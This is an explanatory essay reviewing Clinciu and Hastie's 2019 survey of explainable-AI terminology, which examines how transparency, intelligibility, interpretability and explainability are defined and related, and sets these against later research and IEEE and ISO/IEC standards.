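# Clinciu and Hastie's "A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology" (2019)

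## What is the survey, and how was it made?

In *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (2019), Miruna-Adriana Clinciu and Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh examine four words that AI researchers often use interchangeably: transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. The words are used in explainable AI (XAI), research that aims to make the decisions and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Clinciu and Hastie collect dictionary entries and quotations from earlier papers for each word, and draw a diagram of how the four relate. The paper takes up six pages of a workshop's proceedings (pages 8 to 13), and the last two contain only acknowledgements and references.

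The workshop, NL4XAI 2019, was a half-day event within the International Conference on Natural Language Generation in Tokyo on 29 October 2019. Natural language generation (NLG) automatically produces text or speech in a human language. The organisers, Jose M. Alonso and Alejandro Catala, hoped it would let AI systems explain their decisions to people interactively, as a complement to charts. Their introduction to the proceedings, *1st Workshop on Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), records that four of the eight regular submissions passed double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The survey was one of the four. According to its bibliography, Clinciu and Hastie consulted two of their three dictionaries on 10 November, so they were still revising the text almost two weeks after the workshop.

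The oilfield company Schlumberger paid for the research through a doctoral programme at its Cambridge research centre. Clinciu was a doctoral student working on generating explanations in natural language. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) later examined which standard measures of generated text suit explanations. Hastie, the supervisor, works on human-robot interaction and co-wrote *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), which presents a method for describing in words what an unmanned vehicle is doing when nobody can watch it directly.

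### From readable rules to black boxes

A black-box model is one whose steps from input to output people cannot follow. If a bank uses one to decide on loans, an applicant who is turned down sees only the application and the refusal. The bank's engineers may understand little more, even with full access to the model. They can print every number in a neural network, but turning those numbers into reasons is much harder because such models usually spread their representations over many parts and process them in parallel (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

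Expert systems, the usual form of AI in the 1970s and early 1980s, were easier to read because they ran on rules that people had written down. The best-known case is MYCIN, which advised doctors on patients with infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, traces the program's explanations back to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed in the programming language LISP the rule behind whatever question the program was asking. At their weekly meetings, the group saw that the same rule in English would give a doctor part of the justification for the question, so they built a translator. In 1973, these translated rules were the only explanations MYCIN could give. Over the next two years or so, Randy Davis replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to its topmost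 goal, and added HOW, which led back down the branches.

Doctors had good reason to want this because they carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting on a program's advice. The project later surveyed 200 physicians and found that high-quality explanation was their most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. But readable rules were not enough. They did not record why their conclusions followed from their premises, which made them poor teaching material, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, adds that work on expert systems helped to distinguish explanations that make sense to users from the justifications AI researchers would present to one another. So even though these programs were not black boxes, people could inspect them and still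 not get a useful explanation.

According to Confalonieri and colleagues, interest in explanation faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, and machine learning revived it. Preece (2018), in *Asking Why in AI*, credits deep learning in particular, the training of neural networks with many layers. These networks could not use MYCIN's solution because they are not symbolic, as *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) points out, and so have no trail of readable rules to print. Researchers turned instead to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates the black box. These methods became so numerous that Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the literature into a hierarchy to keep track of it.

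Earlier researchers had talked of "explanation", but by 2018 "interpretability" had become the more common word, according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*. People were also coming to the field from machine learning, robotics and cognitive science, and they used terms in their own ways. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) found no definitions that these disciplines shared. Clinciu and Hastie wanted to reduce this confusion, and the prospect of regulation and technical standards on transparency gave them a further motive.

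Clinciu and Hastie briefly summarise the history, dating the term "explainable" to the mid-1970s, and then quote two descriptions of XAI. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004), van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso describe XAI as giving the user "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from an order to the resulting behaviour. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada describe it as a research field that tries to make the results of AI systems more understandable to humans. From these descriptions, Clinciu and Hastie conclude that XAI is a field of research devoted to giving decision-making models "the ability to be easily understood by humans".

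Adadi and Berrada support that conclusion well enough. The 2004 sentence is weaker support, because it does not describe a field. Van Lent and colleagues were writing about one feature of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player, as a captain, commands about 120 soldiers. After a mission, the player could click on a soldier and ask about the platoon's behaviour. The "order" in the quotation is the player's order to those troops. The survey also drops the sentence's opening words, "Ideally, this", so a hope about one program reads like a general account of explainable AI. The analysis of the four terms does not depend on this slip, but the slip is a reason for some caution, because the survey consists largely of short quotations and someone reading only the survey could not notice the change.

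### How the authors chose their material

Clinciu and Hastie describe in two sentences how they selected papers. They first picked papers by relevance and keywords, then selected by hand those that define or describe the terms, or that examine how the terms differ, resemble each other or connect. They also looked up words related to the four technical nouns in the Cambridge, Longman and Oxford English Dictionary, using the adjectives "transparent" and "intelligible" and the verbs "interpret" and "explain". They put the quotations from papers into four tables, one for each term, and emphasised the words that seemed to link one entry to another. In the discussion around each table, they argue for that term's place in the diagram.

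The tables hold 13 entries: three for transparency, two for intelligibility, three for interpretability and five for explainability. They come from 12 papers, because Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's survey of explanation in machine learning supplies two of the five on explainability. Ten of the papers deal with AI or machine learning and date from 2016 to 2019. The other two are a 2009 study of context-aware applications (software that senses its user's circumstances and acts on what it infers) and a 2012 task-force report in the journal *Value in Health* that gives advice on good modelling practice. The running text quotes several more papers, and the bibliography lists 34 works besides the dictionaries.

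A systematic review would have to report much more than this. Reviewers follow and publish a fixed protocol so that someone else could repeat the search and find the same papers. For example, Anjomshoae and colleagues systematically reviewed research on robots and software agents that explain their own behaviour. Altukhi and Pradhan's *Systematic Literature Review* (2025) collected definitions of XAI from research on education, following PRISMA, a widely used set of guidelines for such reviews.

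| | Clinciu and Hastie | Anjomshoae and colleagues | Altukhi and Pradhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | none named | IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, ACM, Google Scholar | IEEE, Scopus, ACM |
| Search terms | "key words", not listed | listed | listed |
| Publication dates | no limits stated | 2008–2018 | January 2020–August 2023 |
| Papers found at first | not stated | 303 | 2,690 |
| Papers kept | 12 in the tables | 62 | 19 |

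Published counts let readers catch mistakes. For example, Altukhi and Pradhan report that they excluded 2,473 of 2,690 titles and had 236 abstracts left to review, but the subtraction leaves 217, which also fits their next step. Readers can't check Clinciu and Hastie's selection this way, or find out which papers they considered and rejected.

Clinciu and Hastie also do not count how often researchers use a term in a given sense. Thirteen hand-picked quotations can show that somebody has used "interpretability" in a certain way, but not whether one researcher in three does so or one in a hundred. Altukhi and Pradhan do not set out to measure this either, but their list gives a hint of it. Three of their 15 definitions are nearly identical, all describing human experts who can understand "the results of the solution", so researchers are evidently reusing that wording.

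How much the hand selection matters depends on what the reader wants from the paper. Picking by hand is a sensible way to find definitions, since an author can use a word on every page without defining it, and a few examples are enough to show that usage varies. A stricter method would probably not have settled the vocabulary, since Altukhi and Pradhan used one and still report that XAI has no standard definition. Clinciu and Hastie recommend an empirical analysis of research papers as future work, which would supply some of what their own selection lacks.

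### What the survey covers

Most of the material comes from machine learning. Two of the earlier accounts of transparency come from work on recommender systems, which suggest items such as artworks to a user, and much of the discussion of intelligibility comes from context-aware computing. A section on NLG follows the four terms, which suits the workshop. It draws on older models of how a program decides what to include in an explanation and how to phrase it, and on work about adapting the explanation to the user.

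The survey mentions robots only in a passage on rationalisation, which means explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. This is a little surprising given Hastie's field, and it means the survey leaves out some vocabulary. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2020) attributes the variety of terms in robotics partly to the social cues available to a machine with a body, and partly to authors using the same terms in different ways. One of these terms is legibility, roughly how easily an onlooker can tell what a robot is about to do. Anjomshoae and colleagues list it with understandability, explicability, predictability and readability, though they too decline to compare the terms.

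The concept of explicability would have been useful to Clinciu and Hastie. As Anjomshoae and colleagues report, a robot is explicable when its plans match what a person expects, so it doesn't need to explain them. This is close to the case Clinciu and Hastie use to distinguish interpretability from explainability, in which people can understand a model without an explanation.

Most of the definitions in the survey come from other people, although Clinciu and Hastie write in their conclusion that they have introduced the terms and "their concrete definition". Their own contribution is mainly a Venn diagram showing how the four words relate to one another, which they present as their interpretation of the field. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) starts from the same lack of consensus but sets out its own notation and short definitions for explainability, interpretability, transparency,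 fairness and explicitness.

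## What do its four terms mean, and how does it relate them?

Clinciu and Hastie treat transparency as the broadest of the four terms and the other three as aspects of it. The dictionary definitions they cite can't establish that order, because they define the words through one another. Cambridge defines "transparent" as "clear and easy to understand" and "intelligible" as "clear enough to be understood", while the Oxford English Dictionary lists "to explain" among the senses of "interpret". Any firm distinction between the terms therefore has to come from the technical literature.

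### Transparency

Clinciu and Hastie describe transparency partly through its opposite, the black box, which has the least transparency. The most detailed account they quote is from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton describes transparency as "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works" and looks for it at three levels.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Size matters more than the type of model, so Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

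Decomposability requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might cover all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple. Readable parts can also mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

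Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Researchers still use the three levels, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) orders them so that a simulatable model must also have the other two properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies algorithmic transparency to the calculation from input to output instead of to training.

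The survey quotes Lipton accurately, apart from dropping "entire" before "model", but it reverses his ordering of the terms. Lipton treats interpretability as the broader term, covering both transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else we can learn from the model). Clinciu and Hastie place interpretability under transparency and don't mention the reversal, which could easily confuse someone who reads both papers.

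They also cite Cramer and colleagues, who studied a system that recommends art and used "transparency" to mean giving users insight into how a system works, for example by explaining its choices. A recommender could become more transparent in this sense by telling a visitor why it suggested a painting, even if nobody could follow its calculations. Lipton's sense requires some grasp of the mechanism. Clinciu and Hastie don't choose between the two senses, although the choice determines what belongs in their diagram.

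### Intelligibility

Clinciu and Hastie begin their discussion of intelligibility with Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, who wrote in 2001 that context-aware systems should be able to show users what they have inferred, the basis for the inference, and what they are doing in response. For instance, a phone that silences itself during meetings would have to show that it had inferred a meeting, that it had used the calendar to do so, and that it had turned the ringer off.

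Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, give a more exact definition of intelligibility, but the survey's table cuts it short. In the table, a model is intelligible to the degree that a user "can predict how a change to a feature". In the original, the user predicts how that change will alter the model's output, and must also have control over it, being able to "reliably modify that response curve".

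Control matters in one of Weld and Bansal's examples, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In the model, a history of asthma lowered the estimated risk, probably because asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive care. The model adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features, so an expert could find the asthma term and set it to zero.

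Weld and Bansal prefer their criterion to simulatability. Anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a model might judge whether a text is positive or negative by combining weights for thousands of words. Most people couldn't work out its result in their heads, but they could look up one word's weight and see what removing that word would do.

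Clinciu and Hastie conclude that a system can become intelligible through explanations, interpretations or both, among other ways. Weld and Bansal similarly say that developers can use an inherently interpretable model or map an inscrutable one to a simpler model that people can understand. The simpler model's explanation, however, "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates".

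### Interpretability and explainability

Cambridge defines "interpret" as deciding what something is intended to mean, which a reader can do alone. It defines "explain" as making something clear by describing it or giving information about it, which people usually do for someone else. This difference is the best support the dictionaries offer for separating the two terms, though Clinciu and Hastie don't point it out.

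The three quotations in Clinciu and Hastie's table on interpretability are about different things. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss methods that treat a model as a black box and interpret it from outside. Gilpin and colleagues use interpretability as a standard for judging explanations, alongside completeness. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract knowledge about relationships in data. Clinciu and Hastie don't reconcile these uses or offer their own definition. They say only that interpretability intersects with explainability, because "some models may be interpretable without needing explanations".

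The survey also lists Shapley values as a way to gain insight into a model through interpretation. Shapley values divide a model's prediction for one case among its input features. They are normally a post-hoc method, because researchers usually compute them after training, often for models they can't read. Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), which the survey cites, shows that different ways of computing Shapley values "give very different results", and that some can assign importance to features the model never uses.

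Clinciu and Hastie do commit to a definition of explainability. They write that in most uses the term means providing a way to improve the user's understanding, whoever the user is. They adopt a division of users into developers and AI researchers, domain experts, and lay users. Because their definition depends on whether the user understands more, the same text could explain a decision to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

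The table on explainability gives this definition little support, because none of its five entries defines explainability apart from interpretability. One entry describes explanation as closely related to interpretability, one describes inherently interpretable models, and two are about interpretability. The fifth, from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), contradicts the survey outright: "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'."

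The quotation is accurate, but the same passage contains a distinction that Clinciu and Hastie could have used. Miller treats *explanation* as one way for an observer to understand a decision, and making decisions that are inherently easier to understand as another. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, say more directly that explanation "differs from interpretability", which they describe as a feature of an algorithm that lets people inspect it. The survey cites their paper, but only in its section on language generation.

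The survey misquotes *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It runs together sentences from two paragraphs to say that interpretability "cannot be manipulated or measured" and "could be defined by people, not algorithms". The survey omits "directly" before "manipulated", and the original paper says that what counts as interpretable "is defined" by people.

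Without "directly", the quotation contradicts the paper's own method, which is to vary things that may affect interpretability and measure what people can do as a result. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its formula. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it overpriced an unusual apartment. Too much detail may have distracted them, since the difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew attention to the unusual features. So being able to inspect a model may not help its users with every task.

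### The Venn diagram

The diagram places intelligibility, interpretability and explainability within transparency, and the last two overlap. Its caption adds a restriction: "excluding post-hoc interpretation".

Clinciu and Hastie add that interpreting a model is "fundamentally different" from explaining why a system behaves as it does. They don't spell out the difference, but their definitions suggest one. Interpreting means examining a model and working out what it does, which an engineer can do without telling anyone, provided the model is readable. Explaining means giving someone, such as a customer, information that improves their understanding. The explanation has to suit that person, but they need not see the model, which may be unreadable.

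This is a sensible distinction, but the diagram doesn't represent it well. If interpretability and explainability only partly overlap, some systems should be explainable without being interpretable. Black boxes with post-hoc explanations are the obvious candidates, but the caption seems to exclude them. A network that learns to produce its reasons together with its decisions may be excluded too, since Lipton classes a recommender of roughly this type as post-hoc. If no system is explainable without being interpretable, explainability lies wholly inside interpretability rather than partly overlapping it. Perhaps Clinciu and Hastie meant to exclude post-hoc interpretation but keep post-hoc explanation, but they never say how the two would differ.

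### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's scorecard starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 20 for a steady income, subtracts 30 for a missed payment and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with a steady income and a missed payment scores 50 + 20 − 30 = 40, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can do this sum, and each number has a plain meaning. If the bank set the points by hand, there is also no training procedure to understand. Real lenders use similar models. Lipton reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which also combines weighted features, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason.

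The scorecard meets Weld and Bansal's definition too. The applicant can see that the score would have been 70 without the missed payment, and the bank can change how the card responds. Cutting the penalty from 30 points to 10 would raise this applicant's score to 60. The card is therefore transparent, intelligible and interpretable before anyone explains it. But if the bank keeps the card secret, only its staff can interpret it. This is why Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), want researchers to ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is.

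If a deep network refuses the same applicant, the bank could send the refusal alone, add a score for each feature, or add a sentence written by a separate program.

| What the applicant receives | Can people follow the model? | Place in the survey's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes | Interpretable without an explanation |
| Scorecard and a letter giving the reason | Yes | Both interpretable and explainable |
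| Network's refusal alone | No | Black box, the lowest level of transparency |
| Network's refusal with feature scores | No | The text treats such scores as interpretation; the caption excludes them if they are post-hoc |
| Network's refusal with a generated sentence | No | Explainable if the sentence improves understanding; the caption appears to exclude it |

Feature scores can depend on a choice the applicant doesn't see, even though they may look like the points on the card. Some Shapley methods compare each case with a reference case, and the card shows how much the choice of reference matters. If the reference applicant has neither a steady income nor a missed payment, and so scores 50, the income contributes +20 and the missed payment −30. If the reference applicant has a steady income and no missed payment, and so scores 70, the income contributes 0 and the missed payment −30. Both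 sets of contributions correctly bring the total to 40. Someone with the card can see why they differ, but someone who receives only the network's feature scores cannot.

Feature scores also don't make the network itself interpretable. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties interpretability to what a person can understand from the predictor alone, and by that standard the network is still a black box. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) similarly reserves "transparent" for models that are interpretable by themselves.

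Whether the explained network belongs in the diagram depends on the sense of transparency used. For Lipton, transparency requires people to understand the mechanism, which excludes the network. Cramer and colleagues suggest that explaining a system's choices is enough, so a good explanation would qualify the network for inclusion. The caption fits Lipton's sense. But Clinciu and Hastie also write that explanations in natural language can make a system intelligible. For a network like the bank's, a separate method would have to produce those explanations, so this claim requires the looser sense.

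### Explanations in words

Clinciu and Hastie consider natural language an intuitive medium for explanations that a program can tailor to the user. For comparison, they use Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale's design for natural language generation (NLG), in which a program selects the content before wording it.

Selecting content is difficult even when the model is as simple as the scorecard. Miller argues from research in philosophy and psychology that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *instead of something else*. If the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, the answer is the missed payment. If the applicant asks why another person with a missed payment scored only 20, the answer is the applicant's steady income. The applicant's score is 40 in both cases, so the program has to work out which comparison the user has in mind.

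The survey then turns to rationalisation, which Ehsan and colleagues tested with the arcade game *Frogger*. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and collected 225 pairs of actions and comments. From these they built a grammar that produced suitable sentences for each situation, and used the sentences to train a neural network to translate the game's state and the agent's move into English. On three versions of the game, the network's sentences matched the appropriate rule of the grammar 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common rule. These figures measure how well the sentences fit the situation as human players described it, not whether they give the agent's actual reason for moving.

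In a second study, 53 people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationalisations, and one participant said they made it possible to "get into" the robot's mind. But Ehsan and colleagues say that rationalisations need not reflect the true decision process, although they should give some insight into what the agent is doing.

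The survey quotes a list of rationalisation's benefits, including a real-time response, but leaves out the loss of accuracy, although the original describes rationalisation as "sacrificing absolute accuracy for real-time response". Lipton, whom Clinciu and Hastie cite elsewhere, warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

The bank could run into this problem if it trained a program on loan officers' comments. The program might produce a sentence citing the missed payment because officers often cite one, even if the network had relied mainly on the applicant's postcode. The applicant might find the sentence satisfying and try to fix the wrong thing before applying again. Under Clinciu and Hastie's definition, explainability should improve the user's understanding, so this sentence would not qualify. Yet they present rationalisation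 as one way of providing explanations, without requiring it to match how the system made its decision.

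## Does its case for a common vocabulary hold up?

Clinciu and Hastie argue that researchers use the four terms interchangeably, which causes confusion, and that standard terms will matter more as regulation and technical standards begin to require explainable systems. They conclude that the field should work towards standard terminology and be careful about using one term in place of another.

Adopting a common vocabulary and distinguishing "interpretability" from "explainability" are separate recommendations. Researchers could agree on a standard vocabulary in which the two words mean the same thing, and then swapping them would do no harm. The case for distinguishing them therefore also depends on whether they mark a difference worth keeping. Clinciu and Hastie think they do, because they consider interpreting a model and explaining its behaviour to be different activities, but they defend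 this only briefly.

### Mixed usage and the confusion it causes

Other reviews confirm that usage is mixed. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that machine learning researchers often treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Some use "interpretable machine learning technique" for a method of explaining a model that people can't interpret. Human-computer interaction researchers sometimes use "transparent system" and "explainable system" as synonyms. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) says the meaning of "transparency" is "even more opaque" than that of the other terms.

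But interchangeable use is only part of the problem. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) names six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that distinguish them. Those who distinguish the terms often do so in incompatible ways, as *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Linardatos and colleagues associate explainability with a model's internal logic. Gilpin and colleagues instead associate interpretability with the model's internal processes, and explainability with answering why a system behaves as it does. Two researchers could therefore follow Clinciu and Hastie's warning against using the terms interchangeably and still misunderstand each other.

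Clinciu and Hastie also give no evidence of harm beyond the mixed usage itself. They don't describe a reader who misunderstood a paper, or an experiment that went wrong because two teams used a word differently. A small example came later, when Graziani and colleagues listed the survey among the six papers that equate the two terms, although it concludes the opposite. The mistake may have come partly from Miller's sentence equating them, which the survey quotes.

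Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, give a better reason to worry. They argue that researchers must define these concepts before trying to build or measure them. They propose an experiment in which a person and a simulated robot would search for disaster victims together. The robot would either just announce a decision ("I am going to search in the kitchen") or also give the reason (nobody has searched it yet). The experimenters would pause the simulation at random moments and ask questions such as which room the robot will search next. To compare the two conditions, they need one name for announcing a decision and another for giving the reason. This shows why a single study needs clear terms, but not why every study needs the same ones.

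### Authors who treat the terms as synonyms on purpose

Some researchers have considered the distinction between "explainability" and "interpretability" and rejected it. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from 12 computer science conferences to review how people evaluate explanation methods. They treat the two terms as equivalent so as not to exclude work because of its wording. This is a good reason, since a review that accepted only one term would miss relevant methods published under the other.

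Nauta and colleagues also suggest a different way to be precise, by breaking the quality of an explanation down into 12 properties, including correctness (whether it truthfully reflects the model) and compactness. A developer who reports these properties tells readers more than one who only calls a method "explainable" or "interpretable". Such detail seems needed, because one in three of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it only with examples that looked convincing.

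Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, follow the dictionary in treating "explain" and "interpret" as synonyms. They observe that data scientists prefer "interpretability" while most policy documents now use "explainability". Treating the words as synonyms suits their paper, which combines technical, legal and economic research. They acknowledge that others use the terms differently, but say these divergences "are not important" except as signs of a lack of consensus.

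*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* merges even more terms, using interpretability to cover comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability. Weld and Bansal use intelligibility to mean being able to predict how a change to a model's input will alter its output. The paper argues that this is one possible way to *measure* interpretability, not a separate goal, so it doesn't need its own name.

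These researchers merge the words but still distinguish a model that people can understand directly from one that needs a separate explanation, an important difference that Clinciu and Hastie could say merging hides. Nauta and colleagues write *f* for a model and *e* for the method that explains it, and if the model is interpretable by design, *e* = *f*. Beaudouin and colleagues separate explanations of a whole algorithm from explanations of a particular decision. They also distinguish transparency from explainability, because an organisation can release raw information that nobody finds easy to understand.

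So swapping the terms can be harmless if writers define them and keep the distinctions they need. But readers may miss the definitions. Nauta and colleagues explain their choice in a footnote and a section on terminology, which someone skimming abstracts won't see. A shared vocabulary would help that reader, if the field could agree on one.

### Three attempts to fix the terms

Three groups have tried to define the terms more carefully than the survey does. Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cover about 400 contributions to the field. Verhagen and colleagues focus on robots and software agents that work with people. Graziani and colleagues held an online round table with 18 invited experts in April 2021 and looked for definitions that would work across eight disciplines, including law, sociology and healthcare research.

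| | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Verhagen and colleagues | Graziani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand the model by itself | The system discloses relevant facts, such as its goals and decisions | People know what the parts do and can simulate the system's behaviour |
| Intelligibility | People understand what the model does without needing its internal structure explained | Not defined; the closest term is "understandability", knowing the disclosed facts and how they are related | The system is understandable and inherently interpretable |
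| Interpretability | The model makes sense to an observer; also, the ability to explain or give meaning in understandable terms | Users can draw their own conclusions from what the system discloses | Someone can translate the system's workings and results into understandable language without affecting its validity |
| Explainability | The model gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear | The system clarifies what it has disclosed by giving causes and connections | A branch of research that generates explanations for complex systems |

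The clearest conflict is over transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a passive property of a model, present whether or not anyone discloses anything about it. Verhagen and colleagues explicitly disagree and treat it as an act of disclosure.

The two definitions can classify the same system differently. If the bank keeps its scorecard secret, the card is still transparent by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, because anyone who saw it could understand it. It isn't transparent by Verhagen and colleagues' definition, because the bank discloses nothing. Now suppose a rescue robot runs on a deep neural network and announces that it will search the kitchen. The robot is at least partly transparent by Verhagen and colleagues' definition, because it has disclosed a decision, but it isn't transparent by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, because the network isn't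 understandable by itself.

Both definitions of "transparency" suit the work they were written for. Someone choosing a machine learning model wants to know whether people can understand it, and someone working beside a robot wants to know what it is about to do. If the field reserved the word for one meaning, researchers would need another word for the other.

Attempts to clarify the terms have also produced new inconsistencies. Verhagen and colleagues point out that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first call interpretability a passive characteristic and then define it as an ability to explain, which sounds active. Verhagen and colleagues also disagree with the terminology in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*. They would call its "explainability" understandability, and its "interpretability" explainability.

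Graziani and colleagues reached a general definition of interpretability but kept separate entries for particular disciplines. In EU law, the term means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic, significance and expected consequences. In sociology, it involves a relationship of trust between people and machines. The group compares views of transparency to views of a car. An engineer thinks of the pistons and how they drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of what the driver knows about starting, stopping and steering. Graziani and colleagues say they want to make people aware of the different definitions and give them common terms to refer to, without imposing one taxonomy. That seems more achievable than agreeing on a single meaning for each word.

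### What regulation and standards require

Clinciu and Hastie's remaining reason for a common vocabulary is that regulation and standards will need one. They name the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and P7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE was then drafting.

The GDPR is a weak example because it uses neither "explainability" nor "interpretability". It uses "transparent" and "intelligible" to describe how organisations must communicate with people, not to classify models. For certain automated decisions, it also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The judges didn't need a standard vocabulary for explainable AI to decide that people are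 entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

P7001 is a better example, because its drafters wanted levels of transparency that an assessor could test. Hastie and 12 others describe the draft in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). In the draft, transparency means that a system or its designers pass information to someone with a stake in the system, such as a user or an accident investigator. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. It is therefore a subset of transparency, as in the survey's diagram, but narrower than the survey's explainability, which applies to any user.

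These definitions support practical tests. The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor checks whether the system has a particular property. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a care robot's user can ask it, "why did you do that?", and a more explainable robot could also say what it would do if the user fell. The requirement of honesty would also rule out a false but satisfying rationalisation, which the survey's definitions don't clearly do.

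However, Winfield and colleagues write that "arguably there can be no universally accepted definition for any given ethical value", and they offer their definition of explainability as a workable one for the standard's purposes. This supports only part of the survey's argument. Standards writers need fixed terms, but they can define them within the document, even if researchers elsewhere continue to disagree. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021.

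The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have taken a similar approach. In September 2025, they published TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). In its introduction, they acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. They adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term, where Clinciu and Hastie use "transparency". Explainability is the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and methods for achieving it include those that help people interpret a system for themselves. The specification is meant to help organisations comply with requirements "labelled one way or another", so it doesn't depend on lawmakers using the same words.

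A draft that ISO/IEC (2025) dated March of that year contains several distinctions that the survey needed:

- **Explanation and interpretation.** An explanation is the result of *expressing* reasons so that people can understand them, and an interpretation is the result of a person *understanding* them. People can reach an interpretation from an explanation or directly from observation. This gives a clear meaning to Clinciu and Hastie's claim that interpreting and explaining are different activities.
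- **Closed box and opaque box.** These are two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives access only to its outputs, while an opaque box is one whose structure or content doesn't reveal its decision process intelligibly. The bank's secret scorecard is a closed box to the applicant but not an opaque one. A deep network remains opaque even if the bank publishes every number in it.
- **Rationale and justification.** A rationale for a decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, which may not be what the system relied on. If the network refused a loan mainly because of a postcode, a sentence about a missed payment could at most be a justification.

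The standards bodies also lean towards defining transparency as disclosure. The draft takes its definition from a general AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022), in which a system is transparent if relevant people receive appropriate information about it. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, classifies the kinds of information they might need (ISO/IEC, 2025). Machine learning researchers who adopted this vocabulary would have to stop using "transparency" in Lipton's sense, which requires people to understand the mechanism. The draft uses "intrinsic interpretability" for a similar property.

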